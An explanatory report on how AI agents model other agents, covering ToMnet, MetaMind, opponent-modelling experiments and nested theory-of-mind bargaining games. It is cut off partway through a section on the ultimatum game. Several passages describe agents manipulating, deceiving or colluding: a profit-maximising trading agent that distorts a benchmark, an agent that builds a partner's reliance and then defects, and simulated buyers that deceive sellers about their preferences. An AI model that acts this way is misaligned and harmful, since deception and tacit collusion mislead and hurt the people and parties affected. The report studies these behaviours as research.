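# AI agents that model other agents: how they do it, and when it leads to manipulation, collusion or cooperation

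## What it means to model another agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Most surroundings that matter in practice contain other agents. A self-driving car shares the road with human drivers, a trading program deals with other trading programs, and an assistant built on a language model talks to a person whose wishes it has to guess. Agent modelling is the study of how an AI agent can represent another agent well enough to predict it. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces some of the earliest work to the beginnings of game theory. The name "opponent modelling" came later, from chess research, and many researchers use it even when the agents aren't opponents. This report uses "opponent model" for competitive settings and "partner model" for cooperative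 ones.

### One agent and its world

For a robot working alone in a warehouse, the state is everything about the warehouse that affects what happens next: the positions of the shelves, parcels and robot, and the robot's battery level. The robot takes an action, the state changes, and the robot receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, the robot improves this policy by trial and error to increase its return, the sum of rewards over time (usually with later rewards counting for less).

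The robot rarely sees the whole state. It gets observations from its camera, and two aisles may look the same even though the parcel is in only one of them. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) points out that a robot that reacts only to its current observation must act the same way in both aisles, even where the right action differs. One remedy is to keep a belief, a set of probabilities over the facts the robot cannot observe, and to update it with each new observation.

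A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what the agent will observe next, given its actions. Cavolowsky (2025), in *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems*, divides it into three components. An encoder compresses the history of observations into an internal state, a transition module predicts how that state will change after an action, and a decoder converts the predicted state into expected observations or rewards. With such a model, a robot can simulate a route before driving it.

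### Why a second agent spoils the prediction

Put a second robot in the same aisles. The next state now depends on both robots' actions, and each has to choose without seeing what the other is choosing at that moment. If the first robot's world model takes only its own action as input, the best it can learn is an average over what the second robot tends to do:

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the second robot's actions a₂

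Here s is the present state and s′ the next one, T is the physics of the warehouse, and π₂ is the second robot's policy. T can stay fixed for years, but if the second robot is learning, π₂ changes, and the left-hand side changes with it. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes two formal consequences. An agent's expected return can change even when its own policy doesn't, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning algorithms no longer hold. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best response to a player who always throws rock, but only until that player learns to throw something else.

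Even if the second robot never learns, its behaviour can look erratic from outside because it has its own camera, memory and reward. It may turn round halfway down an aisle, for example, because it has seen an obstacle that the first robot has not. In poker, the same large bet may come from a strong hand or a bluff. A long history helps to work out what another agent knows, but the older part of that history misleads if the agent has since learned something. As a compromise, some methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey give recent moves more weight.

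Whether an agent benefits from modeling the others depends on the game. Most existing world models represent other agents merely as part of the environment, according to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026). A naive learner, which improves its own reward and treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment, has no way to handle non-stationarity. Yet Maisonhaute and colleagues note that naive learners have done well in a standard set of cooperative combat tasks from the video game StarCraft. *MetaMind* (2026) argues that reliable prediction among several agents requires inference about their hidden goals and beliefs, which is too strong as a general rule.

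### What there is to model, and where the model sits

Albrecht and Stone define an agent model broadly, as a function that predicts some property of the other agent from part of the interaction history. They sort the methods for building such models into seven families.

| Method | What the model predicts | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Probabilities of the next action | Can fit almost any behaviour | May need many observations |
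| Type-based reasoning | The next action, by way of which known type the agent resembles | Adapts within a few moves if the true type is on the list | Misleads if the true type is missing |
| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a quantity | Suits many kinds of property | Can need much data beforehand; hard to update during play |
| Plan recognition | The goal and, in part, the steps towards it | Very useful for long-term planning | Plan libraries are laborious to write; most methods assume an agent unaware of its observer |
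| Recursive reasoning | The next action, by simulating the other's reasoning | Covers beliefs about beliefs | Expensive; assumes a rational agent |
| Graphical models | Action probabilities, from a diagram of the agent's causal beliefs and preferences | Detailed | Scale badly to long sequences of decisions |
| Group modelling | The joint action, goal or plan of a team | Captures coordination inside the team | Very complex |

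The easiest thing to predict about another agent is its next action, and the oldest method is to count its past actions. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, a player who has seen three rocks and one scissors expects rock with probability 75% and scissors with 25%. This method assumes that the other player's behaviour never changes. It also becomes unwieldy when behaviour depends on context. If the context is the last five observations and each can take ten values, there are 100,000 separate tallies to fill. Neural networks avoid the tallies by learning a compact function that generalises from observed situations to similar ones.

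An agent's goals predict its behaviour in new situations better than its habits do. An observer that knows the second robot is heading for the charging station can predict its route through an aisle where nobody has seen it drive. To do this, the observer has to assume that the robot is rational, meaning that its actions serve its goal more or less competently. The observer also has to consider the robot's beliefs, because a robot that wrongly thinks the charger is in the north corner will drive north. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to predict its behaviour from that. The other agents may also be forming beliefs about the modeller, so it has to include itself in what it models, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues.

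The hardest part of another agent to model is its learning rule, which determines how its policy changes in response to what happens to it. Early methods avoided this problem by assuming fixed behaviour, and in 2018 Albrecht and Stone still listed changing behaviour among the open questions. An agent that has a model of another's learning can adapt to it, and can also choose actions that steer what the other agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

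Designers also have to decide where to put the model of the other agent. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes a separate module, splitting the world model's internal state into one part for the environment and one for the teammate. The teammate part is trained to predict the teammate's next action, and an extra term in the training objective discourages it from changing abruptly between steps. During imagined play, the agent can then sample different plausible teammates and prepare for each. The paper reports no experiments, so its central argument, that the split would make the world look more stationary, is still a conjecture.

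The alternative is to build no module and let one general memory store whatever helps. If the network stores information about the partner at all, it does so in the same numbers as information about the shelves. Some networks do form partner models that nobody designed. To find one, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a given fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To test whether the network acts on it, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the network's behavior changes.

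### An example: two types of opponent

Type-based reasoning is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round and knows that its opponent is one of two types. The rock-lover throws rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. The scissors-lover throws scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. The agent starts with a 50% belief in each type, then sees the opponent throw rock, rock and scissors. After each move, it multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that an opponent of that type would make that move, then rescales the two beliefs so that they add up to 100%.

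| Move seen | Probability if rock-lover | Probability if scissors-lover | Belief in rock-lover afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | | | 50% |
| Rock | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Rock | 0.6 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% |

To predict the fourth move, the agent weights the two types' move probabilities by 0.75 and 0.25. The probability of rock is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.2 for paper and 0.3 for scissors. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points on average. Rock earns 0.1 and scissors loses 0.3, so the agent should throw paper. If the agent had only counted the opponent's past moves, two rocks and one scissors, paper and rock would have looked equally good. Knowing the types in advance lets it learn more from the same three moves.

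The same knowledge can mislead the agent if the opponent is of neither type. Suppose the opponent throws only paper from now on. Both types give paper a probability of 20%, so the belief stays at 75% no matter how often the opponent throws it. The agent keeps throwing paper and drawing every round, when scissors would win every round. Albrecht and Stone describe this weakness more generally: the beliefs rank the types on the list but cannot reveal that the list is wrong. An agent of this kind may still perform well if its list includes types sufficiently similar to the true ones, as one did in a grid-world pursuit game that they describe.

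The agent might also choose moves to learn more about its opponent. It loses little by doing this in rock-paper-scissors, but in other settings a test can change how the other player behaves. If an agent cheats once to test its partner's patience, the partner may never cooperate again.

### Best responses, equilibria and training partners

Paper was the agent's best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against a given policy of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the rest. In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium is for both players to throw each option a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium player needs no model of the opponent, since nothing the opponent does can push the player's average below the equilibrium value. But it also gains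 nothing from the opponent's bad habits in the example, averaging zero a round where paper averages 0.2. An agent that always throws paper, however, loses one point every round to an opponent who notices and throws scissors. That loss is its exploitability, which is how far a policy's average falls below the equilibrium value against the opponent best suited to beat it.

Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium is a much less reliable guide to what an agent should do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a coordination game in which two agents each choose A or B. They receive 10 points each if they match and nothing if they don't. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. An agent that knows this still can't tell which to choose unless it knows which convention its partner follows.

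Self-play, the usual way of training, hides the difficulty. An agent trains with or against copies of itself, and the copies settle on a shared convention. Suppose each training run is equally likely to end on A or B. Every agent then scores 10 with its own copy. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, they match only half the time and average 5, a drop that testing only in self-play would not reveal.

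Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, produced such a clash with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, already an old model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers chose the conflicting conventions, the experiment shows that competent agents can fail together, but not how often they would on a real road.

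### One prediction, several outcomes

Hammond and colleagues use the term miscoordination for that failure, in which agents want the same thing but do not achieve it. They classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether we want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives agree. When the objectives only partly overlap and we want the agents to cooperate, the failure is conflict. They define conflict broadly as any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off, so it includes overfishing a lake as well as war. When we don't want the agents to cooperate, as with competing sellers, the failure is collusion, which typically harms a third party. Collusion is tacit when it requires no agreement or communication.

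Manipulation is not listed separately among these three. It means steering another agent's choice by influencing its beliefs, wants or learning, for the influencer's benefit and against the target's interest. Hammond and colleagues discuss it mainly under information asymmetries, one of seven risk factors that can contribute to several kinds of failure. In one of their examples, researchers trained a trading agent only to maximise profit, and it learned to distort a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders about the state of the market.

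A model of another agent predicts what that agent will do but doesn't determine how to respond, so the same prediction can serve any of these ends. In the prisoner's dilemma in Albrecht and colleagues' textbook, two agents who both cooperate lose 1 point each, and two who both defect lose 3 each. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 5. Suppose an agent plays this game repeatedly and correctly predicts that its partner will cooperate first and then copy the agent's previous move. The agent's best response depends on its patience. If it values a point in the next round at more than a third of a point now, it does best to cooperate throughout. If it values that point at less than a third, it does best to defect throughout, and both agents end up losing 3 points a round.

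If the two agents are sellers and "cooperate" means keeping the price high, the patient agent's calculation is the same as before, but customers pay more as a result, and this is called collusion. If the agent knows which round will be the last, it can cooperate until its partner relies on it, then defect in that round, when the partner can no longer respond. This is manipulation if the agent built up that reliance in order to exploit it.

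Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the outcome we want. In their overview of the three failures, they list modelling other agents as a research direction only for miscoordination.

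## ToMnet: a network that learns to predict the agents it watches

The agent in the rock-paper-scissors example began with a list of two opponent types, and it went wrong when its real opponent was neither of them. ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*, learns from examples what sorts of agent it is likely to meet. It predicts what other agents will do in small grid mazes, but it only observes them, and its predictions don't affect what they do. Experiments with it can therefore show whether a network can learn to model other agents, but not whether such a model helps an agent that has something to gain or lose.

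### How the observer works

Each maze is an 11×11 grid with a few walls and coloured objects. At every step an agent moves up, down, left or right or stays put, and it consumes an object by walking onto it. ToMnet receives the whole grid and every move, but no information about the agent's rewards, policy or identity.

ToMnet trains on a long series of encounters, usually with a different agent each time. In each encounter, it gets recordings of a few of the agent's past episodes, and sometimes the opening moves of a new one, and has to predict how the agent will continue. Memorising any one agent is little help, so the network has to get better at predicting a new agent from a few observations. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The network's weights, which stay fixed after training, hold what the agents in the training population have in common. An embedding, a short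 list of numbers that the network computes afresh from each agent's recordings, holds what is specific to that agent.

Three smaller networks, trained together, do the work:

e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode N)

e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char)

prediction = h(current state, e_char, e_mental)

The character net, f, turns each past episode into an embedding and adds the embeddings together, so the order of the episodes doesn't matter and the same network can handle one episode or ten. With no past episodes, the sum is zero and the prediction is based on what agents in general tend to do. The mental-state net, g, reads the current episode, because an agent that has already come across its favourite object will behave differently from one still searching.

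The prediction net, h, combines both embeddings with the current state of the grid. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object before the episode ends, and a predicted map of the squares where the agent will spend its time, weighted toward the near future. The training loss is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to what the agent did.

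### From random agents to trained ones

The first experiment used agents with no goals. Each had a fixed set of probabilities for the five actions, and the researchers drew these sets from a distribution with a parameter α. At α = 0.01 nearly every agent repeats one action almost all the time, while at α = 3 the agents are much more erratic. The best possible prediction is easy to calculate here. After N observed moves, of which n were to the left, the probability that the next move is to the left is

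(n + α) / (N + 5α)

This gives 20% before any observation. One observed step to the left raises it to 96% in the first population but only to 25% in the second, whereas simple counting would give 100% in both. ToMnet's predictions were close to the exact values for the population it had trained on and less accurate for agents from other populations. A version trained on a mixture of the two populations learned to handle both. Rabinowitz and colleagues say this is unsurprising, given what was already known about meta-learning. The experiment mainly confirms that the network does something close to correct inference when the correct answer is known.

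The next experiment used agents with goals. Each maze held four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them, received a small penalty for each move and planned its route perfectly. After observing a single recorded episode of an agent, ToMnet could predict which object that agent would go for in a new maze. In a harder version, it received only one move from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with each extra move. When the researchers limited the embedding to two numbers and plotted it, the agents clustered by favourite object, although they had not told the network what any agent preferred.

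The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, so those agents usually took the nearest object. An agent that walks a long way to the orange object shows that it prefers orange, whereas one that takes a green object next to it may just be avoiding the penalty. After observing one episode, ToMnet predicted that the first agent would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze and that the second would take something close by.

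In the third experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the agents to reach a marked square and then their preferred object. One species was blind and had to rely on its memory of its own moves and rewards. Another could see a 5×5 window around itself but had no memory, and a third had both the window and a memory. ToMnet learned from 120 of these agents, and the researchers tested it on 120 others trained from different random starting points. The table gives ToMnet's average loss on the new agents, with parts of the network removed or disturbed.

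| Version of ToMnet | Loss, next action | Loss, objects consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither character nor mental-state net | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, but with character embeddings shuffled between agents | 1.69 | 0.78 |

A fall from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the typical probability the network gave to the agent's true next move rose from about 33% to 48%. For the choice of object, nearly all the improvement came from the character net, which makes sense because an agent's taste doesn't change between episodes. In the last row, the network did far worse with another agent's embedding than with none, so it was relying on the embedding.

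The network also revealed a difference between agents that its designers had missed. After they added a penalty that limited how much information the embeddings held, the agents with sight but no memory split into two clusters. Agents in both clusters explored mazes by following a wall, with one cluster keeping it on the left and the other on the right.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child watching has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside where the marble is and use where Sally believes it is.

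Rabinowitz and colleagues recreated this in the maze. Whenever an agent stepped on the marked square, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5×5 window notices the swap only if it happens within two squares. In the test scenes, the agent first passed its favourite object, then walked to the marked square and had to decide whether to turn back. The researchers could lengthen the walk so that the swap happened out of its sight. Agents became much less likely to turn back if the swap happened in view, while a swap out of view didn't change their next move.

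ToMnet predicted both patterns even though its input included the whole grid and every swap. The researchers then repeated the comparison in ordinary test mazes, with and without a swap at the moment the agent reached the marked square. The result held, although ToMnet somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents. It also predicted that an agent misled at first would correct its course later. When the population included agents with wider and narrower windows, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour how far each could see and adjusted its predictions.

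In another version, the agents also reported where they believed each object to be, and ToMnet learned to predict those reports from behaviour alone. It correctly predicted more false reports from agents with narrow windows. Training it required the agents' beliefs as labels, which an observer of people or of somebody else's software would rarely have. The agents' reports and actions were also separate outputs from the same memory, so the reports did not control the actions.

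### Did it learn about beliefs or about patterns?

Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin doubt that ToMnet infers mental states. Their paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes ToMnet-N, an open-source model they used to repeat the core experiments, including a false-belief test. ToMnet-N predicts one action at a time, trains on more varied mazes and omits the mental-state net, which they think encourages shortcuts. It predicted the agents' paths accurately, but Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute its success to pattern recognition because about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. Young children pass such tests without comparable training.

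The 2018 paper answers the narrow form of this objection well. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where the objects never swapped places. This network had no false-belief episodes to memorise, yet its predictions in the swap test showed the same pattern. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin's short paper gives no results table and no comparable control. ToMnet-N also lacks the part of ToMnet that follows the current episode, so a weakness in ToMnet-N may not be present in ToMnet.

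A broader form of the objection still applies. A network might pass by learning only that changes far from an agent don't affect its next move. The control doesn't rule this out, because agents that never see a swap still react mostly to what is near them. The mixed population shows that the rule would have to differ between agents, covering a greater distance for those with wider windows, but a rule about distance still falls short of a representation of belief.

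A better test would keep distance constant by comparing two identical agents on the same square of the same maze, only one of which had walked past the object after it moved. Only their histories would differ, so predicting both correctly would require some record of what each had seen. Researchers could then swap the two mental-state embeddings and check whether the predicted routes also swap. The shuffling experiment came close to this. Shuffling the mental-state embeddings raised the next-action loss from 0.73 to 1.20, but that doesn't show whether the information that mattered was about beliefs. The same dispute has arisen over tests of language models.

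### From watching to acting

Rabinowitz and colleagues did not put ToMnet inside an agent that acts, and left that to future work. Such an agent has a harder job than ToMnet did, because it sees only part of the maze, has to plan while it observes, and the others may respond to what it does. It also has to pass its predictions to the part of its network that chooses actions, in a form that part can use.

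Leroy-Stone's proposed world model, which has separate parts for the environment and the teammate, is one plan for this. It builds on Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model and practise inside it. Dreamer keeps a running memory, h, and at each step draws a set of numbers, z, to represent what it can't observe directly. The proposal splits only z, and a decoder must reconstruct the agent's observation from the environment part alone. The components that choose and evaluate actions receive both parts.

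Nothing in the training objective stops information about the teammate's habits from leaking into the environment part. The teammate is visible in the observation, so the environment part has to encode where the teammate is, and both parts draw on the same memory. The proposal only lists benchmarks for testing the division, so it is not yet known whether it would hold. A shorter version in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), is also a design without a full implementation. Another paper in that volume links good coordination with strangers to partner models that arise without a special module.

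*MetaMind* does report experiments. A MetaMind agent learns about agents by studying itself, whereas ToMnet learns by watching a great many others. In the first stage, the agent trains alone and builds a world model that predicts the results of its actions, given its goal. At the same time, it trains an inverse model to infer the goal and beliefs behind its past actions. The correct answers are already available because the goal and beliefs are the agent's own. As a check, the agent feeds the inferred goal and beliefs back into its policy, which should then reproduce the original actions.

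In the second stage, the agent applies the same inverse model to its teammates. It infers what goal and beliefs would have led it to make the same moves, and uses its world model to predict what they will do next. It then merges these predictions into a single summary and plans about 15 steps ahead.

The researchers tested this on 13 combat maps from StarCraft. On one of the harder maps, MetaMind won 80% of battles after limited training. MARIE, a rival world model that pools information from all agents during training, won 72%, and a system whose agents exchange messages won 46%. MARIE was slightly ahead on four of the easier maps. The gap widened when the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. Averaged over eight maps, MetaMind's median win rate in these mixed teams was 62.7%, compared with 25.9% for MARIE. Some of this advantage may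 come from MetaMind's procedure for tuning its inverse model to the newcomer from a short stretch of its behaviour.

These differences are large, but they are hard to attribute to goal inference. On nine of the 12 maps in the paper's table of settings, all the agents share a single goal, so there is no goal to infer. The researchers also never ran MetaMind without its inverse model, which would have directly measured that model's contribution.

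Reasoning by analogy also has a limit. The paper proves that the inference will find the right goal if, roughly, the other agent differs from the observer by less than half the difference between the behaviours that different goals produce. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that thinks very differently, and it may not cover an opponent. The paper lists adversarial settings, unfamiliar goals and hidden partners among its limitations.

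### When an opponent model pays

Petran and Edelkamp ran the kind of comparison that MetaMind lacks in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2027), which they circulated in October 2026 ahead of a conference the following May. Two agents race to collect food in an 11×11 maze, where each can see two squares away in thick fog or five in thin fog. One map has five pieces of food clustered in the middle, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. Both maps are symmetrical, so evenly matched players should each collect half the food.

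The learner's opponent model produces a heatmap that gives, for every square, the probability that the opponent is heading there. It reads up to 50 past observations and the changes between them, which show, for instance, that the opponent has just gone out of view. After each game, the program labels each moment with the food that the opponent reached next, and the model trains on these labels. The learner's main network takes the heatmap as an extra input layer, alongside the layers for walls and food, and estimates the value of each move. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the opponent model in advance on games between scripted players, because otherwise the early heatmaps were noise and the main network learned to ignore the heatmaps for the rest of training.

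The baseline was the same learner without the heatmap. Both versions trained against a scripted opponent that goes for the nearest food. They then also faced an opponent that picks food at random and a tracker, which sees through the fog and tries to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner does. In a blindfold test, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros after training. The table gives the average number of extra pieces of food per game compared with the baseline, on the scattered map in the setting where both versions trained well.

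| Opponent | Fog | Gain with heatmap | Gain when blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest food | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Nearest food | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random food | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random food | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Against the two food-seekers, the heatmap helped the learner collect between a third and two thirds of a piece more food, in a game where an even share is 3.5 pieces. In three of those four rows, blanking the heatmap removed the whole gain, so the learner was using the prediction as it played. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the network never saw a blank heatmap in training, so blanking it both removes information and gives the network an unfamiliar input. Each setting also had only three training runs, and for the random opponent in thick fog, the spread between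 runs was as large as the gain.

The opponent model also helped keep training from collapsing, which the table doesn't show. In a second setting, the learner corrected its estimates after every step instead of looking three steps ahead, which makes training less stable. The baseline often failed in this setting, and on the scattered map in thin fog, all three of its runs ended with less than half of an even share. The version with the opponent model never collapsed. On the scattered map, it kept an advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 pieces even when blindfolded against the food-seekers, so training with the model had produced a better policy, whether or not the policy still used the model.

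It's less certain that predicting the opponent's goal steadied the training. The heatmap condenses a history of observations that the baseline never receives, and some other summary of that history might have worked as well. One comparison supports that possibility. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both versions a map of where the opponent and food probably were, the heatmap version's average advantage in thin fog fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04, partly because the baseline improved and partly because the heatmap version got worse. In thick fog an advantage of 0.60 remained, so predicting where the opponent was going still helped there, even with an estimate of where it was.

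The advantage disappeared in two conditions. One was play against the tracker, at least where both versions had trained well. The learner can infer a food-seeker's destination from its movements, and so learn something new about the maze. The tracker's destination, however, depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. Tracking also reduced the tracker's own food by about 2.2 pieces, while depriving the learner of roughly one.

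The other condition was plentiful food. On the map with five pieces close together, both versions collected about an even share or slightly more whenever the baseline trained successfully, and the heatmap added at most 0.23 pieces. A learner that loses a race there has another piece of food a few steps away, so knowing in advance that it would lose helps it very little.

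## Nested reasoning in bargaining games: deception and excess suspicion

The tracker in Petran and Edelkamp's maze chose its destination by watching the learner, so to predict the tracker, the learner had to predict how it would react to the learner's own behavior. Prediction gets harder when the other agent also predicts what the learner will do. The learner's model of that agent then has to include the agent's model of the learner, which may include another model of the agent, and so on. The order of reasoning is the number of these layers. An order-0 agent predicts the other agent but assumes that the other has no model of it. An order-1 agent assumes it faces an order-0 agent, and an order-2 agent assumes it faces an order-1 agent.

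### Hide-and-seek at three orders

Suppose a hider chooses between an attic and a shed, and a seeker searches one of them. In ten earlier rounds, the hider and the seeker each chose the attic seven times and the shed three times.

An order-0 seeker relies on the hider's past choices and searches the attic. An order-0 hider relies on the seeker's past choices and hides in the shed, expecting to escape 70% of the time. An order-1 seeker predicts that an order-0 hider will be in the shed, so it searches there. An order-1 hider predicts that an order-0 seeker will search the attic, so it also hides in the shed. An order-2 hider expects an order-1 seeker to search the shed, so it hides in the attic.

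| Hider | Against an order-0 seeker (attic) | Against an order-1 seeker (shed) |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (shed) | Escapes | Caught |
| Order 1 (shed) | Escapes | Caught |
| Order 2 (attic) | Caught | Escapes |

The order-1 seeker catches the order-0 hider, and the order-2 hider escapes the order-1 seeker, so in both cases the player one order above wins. But the order-2 hider loses to the order-0 seeker, which only counted. A player two orders above can win, as an order-2 seeker would by searching the shed and catching an order-0 hider there, but it doesn't win reliably. The first two rows also show that agents of different orders can make the same move, so one observation may not reveal how deeply an opponent reasons.

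The hider therefore needs a good estimate of the seeker's order more than it needs a high order of its own. If it thinks the seeker is of order 0 with probability 80% and of order 1 with probability 20%, it should choose the shed and expect to escape 80% of the time. It could also toss a coin, which is the Nash equilibrium strategy, and escape half the time whatever the seeker thinks. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) points out that equilibrium theory avoids these layers of reasoning, but that people deviate from equilibrium play and seem to model each other only to a limited depth. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that people reason 1.6 levels deep on average.

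### Putting the other agent into the state

The warehouse robot that couldn't see its whole surroundings faced what researchers call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended it to several agents by enlarging the state. In their interactive POMDP, an agent has beliefs about pairs:

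interactive state = (physical state, model of the other agent)

model of the other agent = (persona ψ, belief b)

The persona covers what the other agent wants and what it can perceive. The belief b may itself be about models of the first agent, which is where the nesting comes in. When the only uncertainty is about the other agent, the first agent updates its belief after each round as follows:

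new belief in (ψ, b′) ∝ Σ old belief in (ψ, b) × P(other's move | ψ, b) × P(b′ | b, own move), summed over the other's earlier beliefs b

The first two factors are the ones from the rock-paper-scissors example. The third accounts for how the agent's own move changes what the other believes. To calculate it, the agent has to run the other's belief update inside its own. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes how that inner update calls a further update of the first agent's beliefs, and so on down to a level where beliefs concern only the physical world. The agent can use the same calculation to forecast how each of its possible moves would change the other's beliefs, and so plan a deception.

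The layers have to stop somewhere because infinitely nested beliefs correspond to agents that no program can compute. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build from the bottom up. Beliefs at their level 0 are only about the physical state, and beliefs at level 1 are about the state and level-0 models of the other agent. (Their level 1 corresponds to order 0 in this report.)

Even a few layers of nested reasoning require a lot of computation. According to Alon, Schulz and colleagues, an agent of order k with M candidate models of the other agent has to solve M^k ordinary POMDPs. Five candidates give 5 problems at order 1, 25 at order 2 and 125 at order 3. Nesting multiplies the number of these problems, which are already hard for a single agent. Planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's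 size. With an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

### A buyer who takes the wrong fruit

Nitay Alon and co-authors have used interactive POMDPs to study agents that have different orders of theory of mind and partly conflicting interests. Alon (2026), in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, lists three results: a model of manipulation, evidence that too much theory of mind resembles paranoia, and a defence against deeper reasoners. The agents are all simulated and receive no reward for lying or influencing anyone.

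The 2023 study is about a buyer and a seller who meet once. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining the value it places on that fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far away each one was, but not how much the buyer values them, and then sets a price for each. The buyer then purchases one fruit, gaining its value minus the price, and the seller receives the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

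The simplest buyer, which has no model of the seller, takes whichever fruit is worth the walk. An order-0 seller can therefore infer the buyer's preferences from its walk. If the buyer walks eight steps for the apple, the apple must be worth at least about 8 to it, and the seller prices the apple just below 8.

An order-1 buyer anticipates this inference. Suppose the apple is 1.5 steps away and worth 1, while the orange is 8.5 steps away and worth 9. The table shows the results of each choice, without the random noise that the study adds to buyers' decisions.

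| First fruit taken | Gain from first fruit | Later price of orange | Gain from buying orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | About 8.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | −0.5 | About 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The buyer loses a point at first by eating a fruit it doesn't want, but recovers more than three through the lower price. In the simulations, the order-1 buyer took the apple whenever it was within about two steps, whatever its preference. When the apple was seven steps away, a naive buyer would take it if it was worth more than 7, but the order-1 buyer took it only if it was worth at least about 7.5, so that the seller would underestimate how much it liked apples.

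An order-2 seller expects these tricks. When the apple is one step away, the seller learns nothing from seeing the buyer take it, and prices the two fruits equally. If the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer prefers it, since a bluffer would rarely walk that far. An order-3 buyer can do little against such a seller. It behaves much like the order-1 buyer, with small extra deceptions when the fruits are roughly equidistant. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of further orders level off in settings like this one, though they attribute the result partly to their order-2 seller's cautious pricing.

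They also stress that theory of mind produces deceit only when interests conflict. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with no such conflict. Two agents on a 3×3 grid had to swap opposite corners. Without models of each other's beliefs, both headed for the central square, collided and stayed stuck. When one had such a model, it expected the other to go through the centre and went round. In a second task, the same ability led it to search for a new apple while its partner ate the one they both knew about. However, the baseline agents assumed that the other moved at random, so the collision test shows only that sensible prediction helps, not that the agents need to reason about beliefs.

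### Posing as a random bargainer

A repeated game gives a deceiver more time to profit from the other player's false belief. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

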